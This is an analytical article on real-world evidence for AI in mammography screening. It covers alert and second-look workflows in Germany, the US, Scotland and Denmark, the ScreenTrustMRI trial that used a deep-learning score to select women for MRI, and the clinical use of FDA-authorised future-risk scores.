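Some screening programmes and clinics now use AI every day, and their records cover several times as many women as the trials. But these women were not randomly assigned to AI-supported screening, so a difference in outcomes may come from the women, the radiologists or the time of year rather than the software.

The two largest records, from Germany and the United States, both involve a second look after a radiologist has called a mammogram normal. In Germany, an alert prompts the same radiologist to reconsider, while in the United States, a breast imaging specialist reviews the mammogram. AI also plays some part in the first reading in both countries. German radiologists can see beforehand that the software has tagged a mammogram as normal, and American radiologists see the software's marks on every mammogram.

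### An alert to the same radiologist

The German study, PRAIM, covered 461,818 women at 12 sites from July 2021 to February 2023. Two of the study's 119 radiologists read each mammogram, and each could use either the site's ordinary viewing software or a viewer with AI from the Berlin company Vara. The researchers put a woman in the AI group if at least one of her two radiologists reported in Vara's viewer. This group had 260,739 women, and the other 201,079 formed the control group.

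Vara's software gives each mammogram a suspicion score from 0 to 1, but radiologists see only the tags and alerts based on it. The least suspicious mammograms, somewhat more than half, are tagged "normal" in the worklist. For the most suspicious 1.5%, the viewer displays an alert and outlines the suspicious area, but only after the radiologist has recorded a normal reading. All other mammograms get neither. The table shows what happened after the alerts in the AI group, using counts from *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*.

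| Step | Mammograms | Share of the step before |
|---|---|---|
| Score above the alert threshold | 3,959 | 1.5% of the AI group |
| Alert shown, after a normal reading | 2,233 | 56% |
| Alert accepted | 1,077 | 48% |
| Woman recalled | 541 | 50% |
| Cancer found | 204 | 38% |

Radiologists accepted almost half of the alerts, whereas readers in one study of the older CAD software rejected 97% of its marks. After a radiologist accepted an alert, a consensus discussion decided whether to recall the woman, and about half of these women were recalled. Of those recalled, 38% had cancer, compared with 14.5% of all recalled women in the AI group.

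These 204 cancers are the most that the alerts can have added. The researchers write that screening would otherwise have missed them, but for 152,970 women in the AI group, only one of the two radiologists used Vara's viewer. The other may have flagged some of the same mammograms without help, so the claim is certain only where that radiologist had also called the mammogram normal. In one such case, both radiologists had missed an invasive cancer of 9 mm, and both changed their assessment after the alert.

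Radiologists also rejected 1,156 alerts, and the researchers plan to follow these women for two to three years.

### Sixteen seconds for a "normal" mammogram

Radiologists using Vara's viewer spent a median of 16 seconds on mammograms tagged "normal", 30 seconds on those with no advice and 99 seconds on those above the alert threshold. The viewer encourages speed by listing the mammograms tagged "normal" separately, so that radiologists can read them one after another.

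The reading times alone do not show that the tag made radiologists look less carefully. Mammograms with nothing suspicious on them are quicker to read anyway, and the researchers could not measure reading times in the ordinary software. Radiologists themselves may not be able to tell whether they looked less carefully. Pesapane wants trainees to learn to notice when they are reading faster, because automation bias, unlike fatigue, has no warning signs.

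The radiologists' findings are better evidence. The software also scored the control group's mammograms, which allows a comparison between tagged mammograms that radiologists read in Vara's viewer and those they read in ordinary software. The rates below are calculated from the published counts.

| Mammograms tagged "normal" | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 154,891 | 107,164 |
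| Sent to consensus discussion | 5.2% | 5.1% |
| Recalled | 1.2% | 1.1% |
| Biopsies per 10,000 | 5.3 | 8.0 |
| Cancers found | 20 | 25 |
| Cancers found per 10,000 | 1.3 | 2.3 |

Radiologists sent about the same share of tagged mammograms to consensus as in the control group and recalled slightly more women, yet they found cancer only about half as often. They would have sent fewer to consensus if they had simply accepted the tag without checking. At the control group's rate, they would have found 36 cancers instead of 20. The tag may have led them to miss 16 cancers, or roughly one for every 10,000 tagged mammograms. But it may also have caused no misses, because a difference this size among 45 cancers is close to what chance can produce, and the two groups had different mixes of radiologists.

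Even if the loss is real, it is small next to the number of cancers that radiologists found after an alert. Closer reading of the tagged mammograms would also mean recalling many more healthy women. Among the tagged mammograms in the AI group, radiologists recalled 94 healthy women for each cancer they found, compared with about six in the AI group as a whole. The researchers calculated that if nobody had read the tagged mammograms, detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, and recalls 15% lower. The short readings therefore seem a sensible use of time. The interval cancers among women with tagged mammograms could change that judgement, since they will include any cancers that radiologists missed in these short readings.

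### When radiologists choose which mammograms get AI

PRAIM's headline result is that radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, while recalls stayed about the same. These rates are estimates from a statistical model, not the observed rates. The researchers needed the model because radiologists had chosen, one mammogram at a time, whether to use the AI viewer.

Radiologists could already see the "normal" tag in the worklist when they chose which viewer to use. Some read all the tagged mammograms in Vara's viewer and then switched to their ordinary software for the rest. Vara's viewer could not at first enlarge all four images together, which helps with difficult cases, and radiologists' marks did not transfer well between viewers, which was awkward at consensus discussions. The researchers learned of this habit from feedback sessions during data collection and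 had to replace their original analysis plan.

The habit left the control group with more of the suspicious mammograms, and so with more cancer. Radiologists there found about 12.5 cancers per 1,000 untagged mammograms and 0.2 per 1,000 tagged ones. With the same proportion of tagged mammograms as the AI group, the control group would have had a detection rate of 5.2 per 1,000 instead of 6.0, even with no change in how radiologists read. A simple comparison of the two groups' detection rates therefore understates the AI's benefit.

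To correct for this, the researchers estimated each mammogram's propensity score, the probability that it would be in the AI group given its tag and the radiologists who read it. They then used overlap weighting, which gives the most weight to radiologists who read mammograms both with and without AI. A mammogram with propensity p has weight 1 − p if it was in the AI group and weight p if it was in the control group. Suppose one pair of radiologists used AI for 90 of 100 tagged mammograms. Those 90 count for 0.1 each and the other ten for 0.9 each, so both groups have a total weight of 9. A pair that used AI for half of its 100 mammograms would contribute 25 to each group, and a pair that always used AI would contribute nothing.

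| | AI group, counted | Control group, counted | AI group, adjusted | Control group, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 | 6.4 | 6.0 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalled per 1,000 | 44.5 | 38.4 | 37.4 | 38.3 |
| PPV of recall | 14.5% | 15.6% | 17.9% | 14.9% |

Detection was 8% higher with AI by simple count and 17.6% higher after adjustment (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Recalls were 16% higher with AI by simple count but 2.5% lower after adjustment. The switching habit cannot explain this reversal, because it gave the AI group the easier mammograms. Recalls were also more common in the AI group among both tagged and untagged mammograms (9.2% against 7.0% for the untagged). The reversal must therefore come from the adjustment for who read the mammograms, presumably because radiologists who recall many women also used Vara's viewer more. This adjustment is right, but the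 finding that AI did not raise recalls depends on it.

The model corrects only for the factors it includes, so bias would remain if a radiologist also switched viewers because of something she noticed in the images. To check for remaining bias, the researchers repeated the analysis with a placebo, which should have no effect, in place of the AI. They found a difference of 0.8% and concluded that no bias remained. But the confidence interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6%, so it does not rule out a bias more than half the size of the AI's estimated effect. Adding the women's age, breast density and screening round to the model did not change the estimate.

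More than half of the increase in detection came from in situ cancers, which rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women. Invasive cancers rose from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, an increase that could be due to chance. Some in situ cancers would never have caused harm, so the increase of one cancer found per 1,000 women may overstate the benefit.

Vara paid for the study and helped design it, interpret the data and write the paper. Three of the 14 authors are employees with stock options, and five others took part as radiologists and customers of the company. But the authors published the anonymised data and analysis code, so outsiders can test the adjustment.

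### A specialist looks again

American radiologists normally read alone, so no colleague can catch a cancer they miss. In *Equitable impact of an AI-driven breast cancer screening workflow*, Louis, Wakelin and colleagues (2026) report on ASSURE, a study of DeepHealth's software at 109 imaging sites in California, Delaware, Maryland and New York. They compared 208,891 tomosynthesis screens from August to December 2022, after the software was introduced, with 370,692 from September 2021 to May 2022.

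The first radiologist reads each examination with the software's output on the screen. The software assigns the examination to one of four categories of suspicion (minimal, low, intermediate or high) and draws boxes around suspicious spots. If the radiologist does not recall the woman but the software's score is above a set threshold, the examination goes to a breast imaging specialist, whom the practice's leaders have picked for experience and past results. If the specialist agrees with the radiologist, the result stands. Otherwise, the two discuss the case and the first radiologist makes the final decision.

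Specialists reviewed 16,763 examinations, or 8.0%. An earlier run of the same kind of review suggests how often they agree with the software. Kim, Holt and colleagues (2024), in *AI Driven Safeguard Review Process Helps Detect Aggressive Breast Cancers*, describe 40,532 screens at one community practice. The software sent 2,296 of them for review. The specialist judged 130 of these (5.7%) to be possible misses, and 41 of the women had cancer. Radiologists had found 219 cancers without the review, so the review raised the total by 19%. Nine of the 41 cancers were aggressive by the researchers' definition, about the same share as among the other cancers.

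In ASSURE, cancer detection rose by 21.6%, from 4.6 to 5.6 per 1,000, with similar relative gains across racial and breast density groups. The recall rate rose from 10.6% to 11.1%. At the earlier rates, radiologists would have recalled about 22,030 of the women screened with AI and found 959 cancers. They recalled 23,278 and found 1,166. That is one more cancer for every six additional recalls, compared with one for every 23 recalls before the change.

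The study compared two periods, so anything else that changed in 2022 could have contributed to the increase. Louis and colleagues reduced this risk by including only radiologists who read regularly in both periods, and the results held after they adjusted for age, race, density and the individual radiologist. The restriction excluded 83 radiologists who had read too few examinations during the AI period, so the study provides little evidence about occasional readers. Older CAD software was running in both periods, so the increase is relative to reading with CAD, not to unaided reading. The researchers could not separate the effect of the marks from that of the specialist's review, and they had no data on interval cancers.

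DeepHealth was more involved in the US study than Vara was in the German one. Seven of the nine authors are employees or shareholders of DeepHealth, and the other two consult for it. The data are not public. The workflow is also a commercial product, which Imaging Technology News (2025) describes as central to the Enhanced Breast Cancer Detection programme of RadNet, the imaging chain that owns DeepHealth.

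### General radiologists recall more women

General radiologists, rather than breast specialists, read about 70% of American screening mammograms, according to the DeepHealth statement *Study Shows AI Can Bring Specialist-Level Breast Cancer Detection to More Patients* (Axente, 2026). *Multistage AI-Driven Workflow Improves General Radiologist Screening Mammography Performance* (McCabe, Louis and colleagues, 2025) presented the first results from a comparison of the two groups in the same roll-out, covering 60 general radiologists and 35 with fellowship training in breast or women's imaging. The full paper appeared in *Radiology* in July 2026, again with a DeepHealth data scientist as lead author.

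With the AI workflow, the general radiologists' detection rate rose from 3.76 to 4.99 cancers per 1,000, after adjustment for differences between patients and between radiologists. The specialists' rate rose from 4.47 to 4.76, which could be chance. *Mammography Study Suggests AI Can Bolster the Ability of General Radiologists* (Hall, 2026) reports that the general radiologists' recall rate also rose, from 9.06% to 10.40%. They recalled 13 more women per 1,000 and found about one more cancer. The share of recalled women who had cancer rose from 3.38% to 3.89%, so the radiologists were not just recalling more women at random.

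It is unclear why the general radiologists recalled more patients. They may have followed the software's marks, or the specialist may have persuaded them after a review. According to Hall, the researchers also acknowledge that knowing about the review may have influenced recall rates. A radiologist who expects a specialist to check her work might recall a doubtful case to avoid being corrected, or she might be less careful because she expects someone else to catch what she misses. In the accompanying editorial, the radiologists Simone Schiaffino and Andrea Cozzi welcomed the general radiologists' improvement but questioned whether the review was efficient.

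Pesapane contrasts this result with the drop in sensitivity in the Nottingham reading experiment. He thinks the studies had opposite results because of the human reader, not the algorithm. But the Nottingham drop was only on cancers that the software had missed, whereas the American figure covers all the cancers that screening found. The specialist reviews only mammograms that the software rates as suspicious, so this review would not catch cancers that the software misses.

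### Who reconsiders, and who decides

In the Scottish GEMINI evaluation, de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026) followed 10,889 women in the Grampian region (*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*). Two readers assessed each mammogram and reached a final decision without AI, with arbitration where necessary. Two or three arbiters saw the software's opinion and the areas it had marked only if that decision was against recall and the software recommended recall. The team included employees of the software's maker, but the team did the analysis in a workspace separate from the company.

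| | Germany | United States | Scotland |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the first reader sees | "Normal" tag or nothing | Category and marks | Nothing |
| Who reconsiders | The same radiologist | A breast specialist | Two or three arbiters |
| Who decides on recall | Consensus discussion | The first radiologist | The arbiters |
| Share of mammograms reconsidered | 0.9% | 5.7%* | 12.4% |
| Women recalled, or judged possible misses in the US, per 100 second looks | 24 | 6* | 4 |
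| Second looks per cancer found | 11 | 56* | 122 |
| Cancers found this way per 1,000 women screened | 0.8 | 1.0* | 1.0 |

*From the earlier run at one practice that Kim and colleagues describe.

Second looks found about one cancer per 1,000 women in all three systems, but the Scottish arbiters needed 11 times as many looks per cancer as the German radiologists. The main reason is probably that Vara's software has a higher threshold. It issues alerts only for the 1.5% of mammograms it rates most suspicious, while the Scottish software recommended recall for 14.6%. The high German acceptance rate therefore doesn't show that German radiologists trust AI more. The programmes also differ in what came before the second look, since Scottish women are screened every three years and two readers had already checked their mammograms, while American women are often screened every year and one reader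 had checked theirs.

The purpose of a second look depends on whether the first reader has already seen the AI's output. A German radiologist who gets an alert may never have noticed the spot, and can correct the oversight in a minute or two. An American radiologist already has the software's marks on her screen when she calls the mammogram normal. The specialist who takes the second look is then often reviewing her judgement that a mark was a false alarm, so a fresh opinion is more useful than another reminder.

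Asking the same radiologist to reconsider takes few resources, but she may be slow to accept that she was wrong. If she rejects the alert and the other radiologist has also called the mammogram normal, the woman gets a negative result and no colleague has to review the rejection. A specialist has no earlier opinion to defend, but in the American system the specialist can only advise, and the original radiologist makes the final decision. Letting either of them order a recall would catch more cancers and produce more false alarms.

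The second looks take little time. In Scotland, 63% took 30 seconds or less. Arbiters recalled 0.8% of women after reviews that short and 17% after reviews of one to two minutes. Arbiters would naturally spend longer on mammograms that worried them, so the difference does not necessarily mean that quick reviews were careless. When they rejected the software's advice, their most common reason, in 54% of cases, was that the area had not changed noticeably since the last mammogram. In another 30%, the area showed benign features. Follow-up of the 1,290 rejections is still to come.

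A recall takes far more staff time than a second look. In the talk *Experience with introduction of AI in Breast Cancer Screening*, Vejborg (2026), the head of Copenhagen's screening programme, estimates that one diagnostic examination takes as much staff time as 30 to 50 single readings. By that measure, the 55 additional recalls in Scotland took more time than the 1,345 reviews that led to them. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* reports that if the recall rate rose from 3.2% to 5.5%, the added work would outweigh the time saved by replacing one of two readers with AI.

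### Denmark and other programmes

Denmark's Capital Region, which includes Copenhagen, has used AI since November 2021, mainly to save radiologists' time. The software, Transpara, is the first reader for mammograms with low scores, and one radiologist is the second. If the two readings differ, the case goes to a consensus discussion, where a radiologist always decides. Two radiologists read all the other mammograms, with the software's help.

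Lauritzen, Lillholm and colleagues compared the periods before and after the change in *Early Indicators of the Impact of Using AI in Mammography Screening*. Cancer detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 women screened, and false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63% of women, according to the University of Copenhagen's *AI successfully helps detecting more breast cancers around Danish capital*. Radiologists had a third fewer readings to do.

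In Vejborg's data, the recall rate fell from 3.09% just before AI was introduced to 2.46% afterwards, but it had been 2.5% in the previous screening round, so the fall may just have been a return to normal. Many women in the AI period had also waited longer since their last mammogram, which gives cancers more time to grow and could raise the detection rate. But among women with similar gaps of about 28 to 32 months, detection still rose from 6.4 to 9.6 per 1,000.

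The radiologists who read the low-scoring mammograms sometimes disagreed with the software. By the end of 2022, their readings and the consensus discussions had led to the recall of 215 of 53,438 women with low scores, and 14 of those recalled had cancer. All 14 cancers were new or had changed since the woman's last mammogram, and only the radiologists could see the earlier images. Comparison with earlier images also led the Scottish arbiters to dismiss more than half of the software's flags, so a lack of earlier images can cause both misses and false alarms.

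Several Swedish regions have also introduced AI-supported screening, as Nordic Life Science's *AI* reports. In Hungary, clinics used AI as an extra reader after double reading, much as in Scotland. *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection* reports that this found 0.7 to 1.6 more cancers per 1,000 women and required readers to look again at 7 to 11% of mammograms. Recall rates have risen in some programmes and fallen in others, which *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* attributes to how programmes set the threshold and handle disagreements, not to the algorithm.

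### Whether readers change over time

The German researchers describe their data as coming from a learning phase and expect that radiologists may respond differently with more experience. The 48% acceptance rate covers the full 20 months, so the rate may have risen or fallen during that time. ASSURE excluded the first two months after the software was introduced, to give radiologists time to adapt, and covered only the next five months.

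Software changes make it harder to detect changes in how radiologists read mammograms. Vara updated its product ten times during PRAIM and replaced the underlying models three times. The Copenhagen programme raised the threshold for low scores in May 2022, and its recall rate fell from 2.72% to 2.29%. The new threshold, the radiologists' growing experience, or both could explain the drop. The Scottish software recommended recall for 14.6% of women, up from 13.0% in older data from the same site, so a radiologist who had learned how often to trust it would have had to relearn that. The rise was possibly because of a software update on the X-ray machines. The company had advised recalibrating its software, but there was no time.

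Readers may work differently during an AI study even when they cannot see the AI's output. In the Scottish evaluation, readers doing ordinary double reading found 9.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 8.0 in the older data, and recalled fewer women. De Vries and colleagues suggest that the readers may have been more careful because they knew about the study, although pandemic delays could also have raised the number of cancers.

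A clinic could look for such changes by tracking each month how many alerts its radiologists accept and how long they spend on low-scoring mammograms. Pesapane suggests that radiologists also write a one-line note each time they overrule the model or it overrules them. To find out whether radiologists miss more cancers, a programme would need a comparison group like PRAIM's, in which they do not see the scores. Kristina Lång, who leads the Swedish MASAI trial, said in AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* that her team is running the software on the trial's control group for this purpose. The team will compare how radiologists performed on low-scoring and high-scoring mammograms with and without AI, and review which interval cancers were visible at the time of screening.

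## Future-risk scores: the MRI trial and first clinical use

A future-risk score gives the doctor a number for a mammogram that has already been read as normal, but no spot to inspect. The doctor can order extra imaging, schedule the next mammogram earlier, discuss drugs that lower the risk of breast cancer, or do nothing.

The best evidence is on extra imaging, which finds cancers that mammograms miss. *AI image analysis as the basis for risk-stratified screening*, a review of the field, describes two large trials. In the Dutch DENSE trial, women with extremely dense breasts who had an MRI after a negative mammogram had over 80% fewer interval cancers than those who did not. In the Japanese J-START trial, adding ultrasound to mammography for women in their forties raised sensitivity from 77% to 91%. But MRI is expensive and trained staff are scarce, so programmes need a way to choose who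 gets it. ScreenTrustMRI, a randomised trial at Karolinska University Hospital in Stockholm, used a deep learning score to select women for MRI. Its main results appeared in *The Lancet* on 30 November 2026.

### How the score chose the women

Researchers at the Karolinska Institute and Stockholm's Royal Institute of Technology built the trial's software, AISmartDensity. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* (Salim, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes its three parts, each a neural network trained on its own task.

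| Part | Training task | What a high value suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | Among women without cancer, separate those diagnosed within five years from those who stayed healthy | Tissue that tends to develop cancer |
| Masking | Rank normal mammograms by how hard radiologists found them to read | A tumour could be hidden |
| Cancer signs | Separate mammograms that show cancer from normal ones | A tumour may be faintly visible |

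The cancer-signs part also uses the output of Lunit's commercial detection system, so AISmartDensity is partly a future-risk score and partly a suspicion score.

The three parts produce numbers on different scales, so the software standardises them before combining them. It subtracts the average for that part and divides by the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread:

z = (x − average) / standard deviation

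A z of 0 is then average, and a z of 1 is one standard deviation above average. The software adds the three z values and adjusts the total for the woman's age. (Salim and colleagues call the combined score an average in one place and a sum in another, but dividing by three would not change how women rank.) A score above 1.97 counts as "very high", a cut-off that picked out the top 8% in older data.

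Women can reach the same total for different reasons. Suppose that, leaving age aside, one woman has 0.3 for risk, 0.2 for masking and 1.6 for cancer signs, while another has 0.9, 1.3 and −0.1. Both total 2.1 and qualify. A radiologist might find something by looking again at the first woman's mammogram, but probably not at the second's. In the trial, 16 of the 36 cancers that MRI found were in women whose risk or masking value was higher than their value for cancer signs. With the breakdown, a doctor could see which kind of concern had raised a score, but not which feature of the image had caused it.

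The software scored the mammograms, and the hospital invited women above the cut-off to have an MRI unless they met a fixed exclusion, such as having breast implants, having been recalled, or already being under surveillance for a strong family history or a genetic mutation. No clinician judged whether a particular woman needed an MRI, and radiologists could not add women to the invitation list or remove them. Because of an image-processing delay, 282 eligible women did not receive invitations. Of the 3,821 who did, 1,315 (34%) agreed to take part. The trial therefore tested a fixed rule for offering MRI, and its results would not necessarily hold if doctors decided case by case which high scores to act on.

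### Late cancers with and without MRI

Counts in the final report differ slightly from those of 2024. According to *AI pekar ut högriskgrupp för cancer efter normalt mammografisvar* (Gudmundsson, 2026), a Swedish report based on Karolinska's own announcement, 4,555 of 59,810 women with negative mammograms (7.6%) had high scores. Researchers randomly assigned the 1,315 participants to an offer of MRI or to ordinary screening alone, and followed them for 27 months, long enough to include the next routine mammogram.

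The main outcome was "early detection failure", which covers interval cancers, invasive cancers larger than 15 mm and cancers that had reached the lymph nodes. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports rates of 4.8 per 1,000 women with MRI and 26.1 per 1,000 without. With a difference of 21.3 per 1,000, the hospital had to offer MRI to about 47 high-scoring women to avoid one such failure.

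That estimate rests on few events. The rates correspond to about three late cancers among the 663 women in the MRI group and about 17 among the 652 in the other group. A rough 95% confidence interval from those counts is about 30 to 120 women per late cancer avoided. The news reports also differ on whether the 4.8 figure describes women who had the MRI (Hall) or women who were offered it (Gudmundsson). This matters somewhat because 16% of the MRI group never had the scan, and leaving them out of the comparison weakens randomisation's protection against bias.

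It is also unclear which cancers the trial counted as late. Three of the 36 cancers that MRI found had already spread to lymph nodes. A quarter of the tumours that surgeons removed, or about nine, measured 17 mm or more, and at most five of those can have been purely in situ. At least four were therefore invasive and over 15 mm, yet the rate of 4.8 per 1,000 amounts to only about three late cancers in the whole MRI group. The researchers probably did not count cancers found by the extra MRI as late, whatever their size. This is defensible, since MRI did find them earlier than they would otherwise have appeared. But finding a 20 mm tumour on MRI is not an early diagnosis in the ordinary sense, and counting such cancers as late would at least double the MRI group's rate.

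Interval cancers alone fell by 19.4 per 1,000, according to Hall, compared with 4.1 per 1,000 in DENSE. MRI eliminated most interval cancers in both trials, so the difference comes mainly from how common they were without it. If 4.1 per 1,000 was a fall of over 80%, the rate without MRI was about five per 1,000 among the Dutch women, whereas it was at least 19 among the Stockholm women. Women selected by AISmartDensity evidently have many more hidden cancers than women selected for extreme density.

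Even so, most late cancers occur in women with lower scores. Gudmundsson gives a rate of just under 3 per 1,000 for women below the cut-off. Among 1,000 women with negative mammograms, about 76 would have high scores, and two of those would have a late cancer if the rate among trial participants applied to all high-scoring women. Nearly three late cancers would occur among the other 924. Offering MRI to every high-scoring woman would avoid about a third of all late cancers if uptake matched that of the MRI group. If only a third of them wanted to take part, as in the trial, it would avoid about one in eight, though more might accept an MRI if getting one did not depend on random assignment.

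### What the scans set off

The 2024 paper reports interim figures for what happened after the MRI, and these can be compared with the final result. The last column shows each count divided by about 14, the number of late cancers avoided in a group of this size.

| | Women in the MRI group | Per late cancer avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Offered MRI | 663 | 47 |
| Had MRI | 559 | 40 |
| Flagged for further tests | 95 | 7 |
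| Had a biopsy | 71 | 5 |
| Diagnosed with cancer | 36 | 2 or 3 |

MRI led to further tests for 17% of the women scanned, about four times the recall rate in Norwegian mammography screening. Of the women sent for further tests, 38% had cancer, compared with 15% of those recalled in Norway. Thirty-five women had a biopsy that found no cancer. Another 24 had an MRI finding that doctors could not locate for a biopsy, and the protocol called for repeat MRI after six, 12 and 24 months. These women had been sent for MRI because of a risk score that did not identify anything on their mammograms, and they now had a finding that could not be resolved immediately.

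Two radiologists then rated each scan on the BI-RADS scale. Cancer was present in 12 of the 14 women they put in category 5, 17 of the 27 in category 4 and seven of the 54 in category 3. The 13% rate in category 3 is high for a category called "probably benign", which on mammograms should mean a cancer risk below 2%. Swedish doctors commonly biopsy such findings anyway, but in a clinic that only repeated the scan after six months, some of these seven women would have waited longer for their diagnosis.

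Salim and colleagues argue that the yield makes MRI affordable. They assume that an MRI costs ten times as much as a mammogram, so the money for 1,000 mammograms would buy 100 MRIs. At 64.4 cancers per 1,000 scans, those MRIs would find about six cancers, roughly as many as the mammograms would. DENSE, which selected women by breast density, found 16.5 per 1,000 scans, or fewer than two cancers for the same money. The rate of 64.4 comes from first scans, which found tumours that had built up over years, and the researchers expect later rounds to find fewer.

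### What the trial leaves open

Nobody yet knows whether the women offered MRI will be less likely to die of breast cancer. Avoiding late cancers could plausibly reduce deaths, but finding more early cancers does not guarantee fewer late ones. AuntMinnie's *Screening breast MRI may be considered for high-risk women* (2026) reports on a *JAMA Network Open* study in which MRI found more early-stage cancers than mammography in high-risk women but did not reduce the rate of advanced ones.

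Overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm, is also unresolved. For every 1,000 women offered an MRI in Stockholm, the scans found 54 cancers, while the number of late cancers fell by 21. The other 33 would have been found at the next mammogram while still small, in later years, or never. Comparing the total number of cancers in the two groups would give a better estimate of overdiagnosis, and following both groups for a decade would improve it further. Salim and colleagues consider the diagnoses timely because most of the tumours were invasive, with only five of the 35 removed by surgery purely in situ. Their argument is reasonable but not decisive, because most of the tumours were also of intermediate grade and sensitive to hormones, features that tend to go with slower growth.

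Having a specialist reread the mammograms might have found some of these cancers at lower cost than MRI. Several mammograms that had been read as negative showed subtle signs in hindsight, and the researchers planned a study in which radiologists would reread the mammograms from the trial. If rereading found half of the 36 cancers, programmes could do that first and keep MRI for women whose mammograms still showed nothing. This is worth testing because, as discussed earlier, short-term risk scores largely detect cancers that are already present.

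The team that built the software ran the trial, at one hospital and with one make of mammography machine. Two of the researchers co-founded a company that develops AI for breast imaging, and Swedish cancer charities and the Stockholm region were among the funders, according to a Russian medical news report, *Искусственный интеллект подсказал, кому после маммографии нужна МРТ груди* (Хусаинов, 2026). The participants were volunteers, who may have been more likely to have cancer than other high-scoring women. AISmartDensity is still a research tool without approval for clinical use, so doctors cannot simply adopt the rule the trial tested.

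### A percentage on request

American clinics can already use a different kind of score, Clairity Breast, which estimates a woman's five-year risk of breast cancer from an ordinary screening mammogram. The company Clairity registered it under the name Allix5. In its authorisation letter, the FDA describes the output as the percentage probability that she will "receive a diagnosis of breast cancer or develop breast cancer" in that time. Clairity applied in September 2024, and the FDA granted the request on 30 May 2025, according to RegDataLab's *510(k) DEN240047*. The application used the De Novo route, which is for devices with no close predecessor on the market, and its approval created a new device class for software that predicts future breast cancer risk. Later products can seek clearance by comparison with an existing one. DeepHealth, the company behind the American second-look workflow,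 reportedly obtained clearance for its product Mammo Risk in November 2026.

According to a copy of the record published by Innolitics, the risk-score software is for women without known breast cancer. It is not intended to detect or diagnose cancer, recommend care, or serve as the sole basis for a clinical decision.

These limits require the doctor to weigh the score against something else, but she can find nothing in the image to weigh it against, and she has no guidance on how much the score should count. ScreenTrustMRI avoided this problem by using a fixed rule, under which a score above 1.97 led to an invitation. An American doctor who sends every woman above some threshold for MRI comes close to treating the score as the sole determinant. If she uses her discretion instead, she is using the score in a way that the trial did not test.

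The ban on using the score for detection is also hard to follow in practice, because a model can predict a diagnosis by picking up a tumour that is already faintly visible. The official definition of the device class refers to "future (incident)" cancer, but a doctor who takes that literally might plan closer monitoring from next year for a woman who needs an ultrasound now.

Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston gave its first clinical score in February 2026. AuntMinnie's *First Clairity Breast cancer risk score given at BIDMC* reports that patients there can ask for the assessment at a routine screening appointment. In Stockholm, the software scored women whether or not they had thought about their risk. The women who request a score in Boston will have heard of it, and some will ask because a relative has had breast cancer. Their average risk may differ from that of the women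 the developers tested the model on.

### What 1.7% means for 1,000 women

Clinicians need a threshold to act on a percentage risk. The 2026 guideline of the National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN), an alliance of American cancer centres, uses a five-year risk of 1.7%. This threshold long predates deep learning. In the 1990s, the American trial of the preventive drug tamoxifen admitted women under 60 if their five-year risk, calculated from a questionnaire, was at least 1.66%.

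If the score is well calibrated, 17 of every 1,000 women who score exactly 1.7% will be diagnosed with breast cancer within five years, or between three and four a year. Women above the threshold have higher risks, so a larger share of them will be diagnosed.

The 1.7% threshold is also just above the median score on the Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium's older calculator. About half of the screens with cancer would have scored below the threshold on that calculator. An image-based score may better distinguish women who will develop breast cancer from those who won't, but a threshold this close to the median will still flag many women who never develop it.

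The trial is weak support for giving an MRI to a woman just above the American threshold of 1.7%, because the Stockholm participants were at far higher risk. Without MRI, 26 of every 1,000 participants had a late cancer within 27 months. A score of 1.7% means 17 cancers of any kind per 1,000 women in five years, or fewer than eight in 27 months if they are spread evenly. Even if all of these were late cancers and MRI avoided the same share as in the trial (82%), doctors would have to offer it to about 160 women to avoid one late cancer, instead of 47. The real number would be higher, because ordinary mammograms would find some of the cancers early.

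Preventive drugs involve a similar calculation. If a drug prevented a third of cancers, treating 1,000 women with a five-year risk of 1.7% would mean about six fewer diagnoses in five years. The other 994 would take the drug without that benefit in those years, and tamoxifen can cause blood clots and, rarely, cancer of the womb. A woman might reasonably make either choice, but her decision depends heavily on the risk estimate being accurate. The drug would prevent about 17 cancers per 1,000 women if their true risk were 5%, but fewer than two if it were 0.5%.

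A clinician cannot check whether a risk score is right for an individual patient. Suppose a woman's five-year score is 1.7% and she has not developed breast cancer five years later. That outcome had a probability of 98.3% if the score was right and 95% if her true risk was 5%, so it barely helps distinguish between the two figures.

Even by following all its patients, a clinic would struggle to check whether the model's risk estimates are accurate. Among 1,000 women with a true risk of 1.7%, chance alone would usually produce anywhere from nine to 25 cancers. A clinic that counted 12 could not tell whether the model had overestimated the risk or the number was low by chance. With 10,000 such women, the range is proportionally narrower, at about 145 to 195 cancers, which is enough to notice a serious error. But few clinics have that many patients with similar scores, and they would have to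 wait five years for the result, by which time the company might well have replaced the model.

### When other evidence points the other way

A doctor usually knows other facts about a woman's risk, and these may conflict with the image. Breast density is the best-documented example. The table shows how AISmartDensity rated the Stockholm women in each density category, based on counts from Salim and colleagues.

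| Breast density | Women | "Very high" score | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost entirely fatty | 6,927 | 8 | 0.1% |
| Scattered dense tissue | 19,170 | 358 | 1.9% |
| Mostly dense | 27,742 | 3,055 | 11% |
| Extremely dense | 5,515 | 682 | 12% |

The European Society of Breast Imaging recommends extra imaging, preferably MRI, for women aged 50 to 70 with extremely dense breasts. The software gave 88% of women in that density category a score too low for an invitation, and 83% of the women it selected had less dense breasts, so the two rules choose largely different women. The trial's yield suggests that the software would find more cancers than density would for the same number of scans. But Salim and colleagues acknowledge that selecting by density might find some cancers that the software would miss, and dense tissue could still hide a tumour on the mammogram of a woman with extremely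 dense breasts and a low score.

The image score is harder to compare with family history. The trial excluded women already under surveillance because of their family history, so it cannot show that a low image score makes their extra imaging unnecessary. About a fifth of the women who had the MRI reported a relative with breast cancer, but the researchers lacked the information to calculate participants' traditional risk scores.

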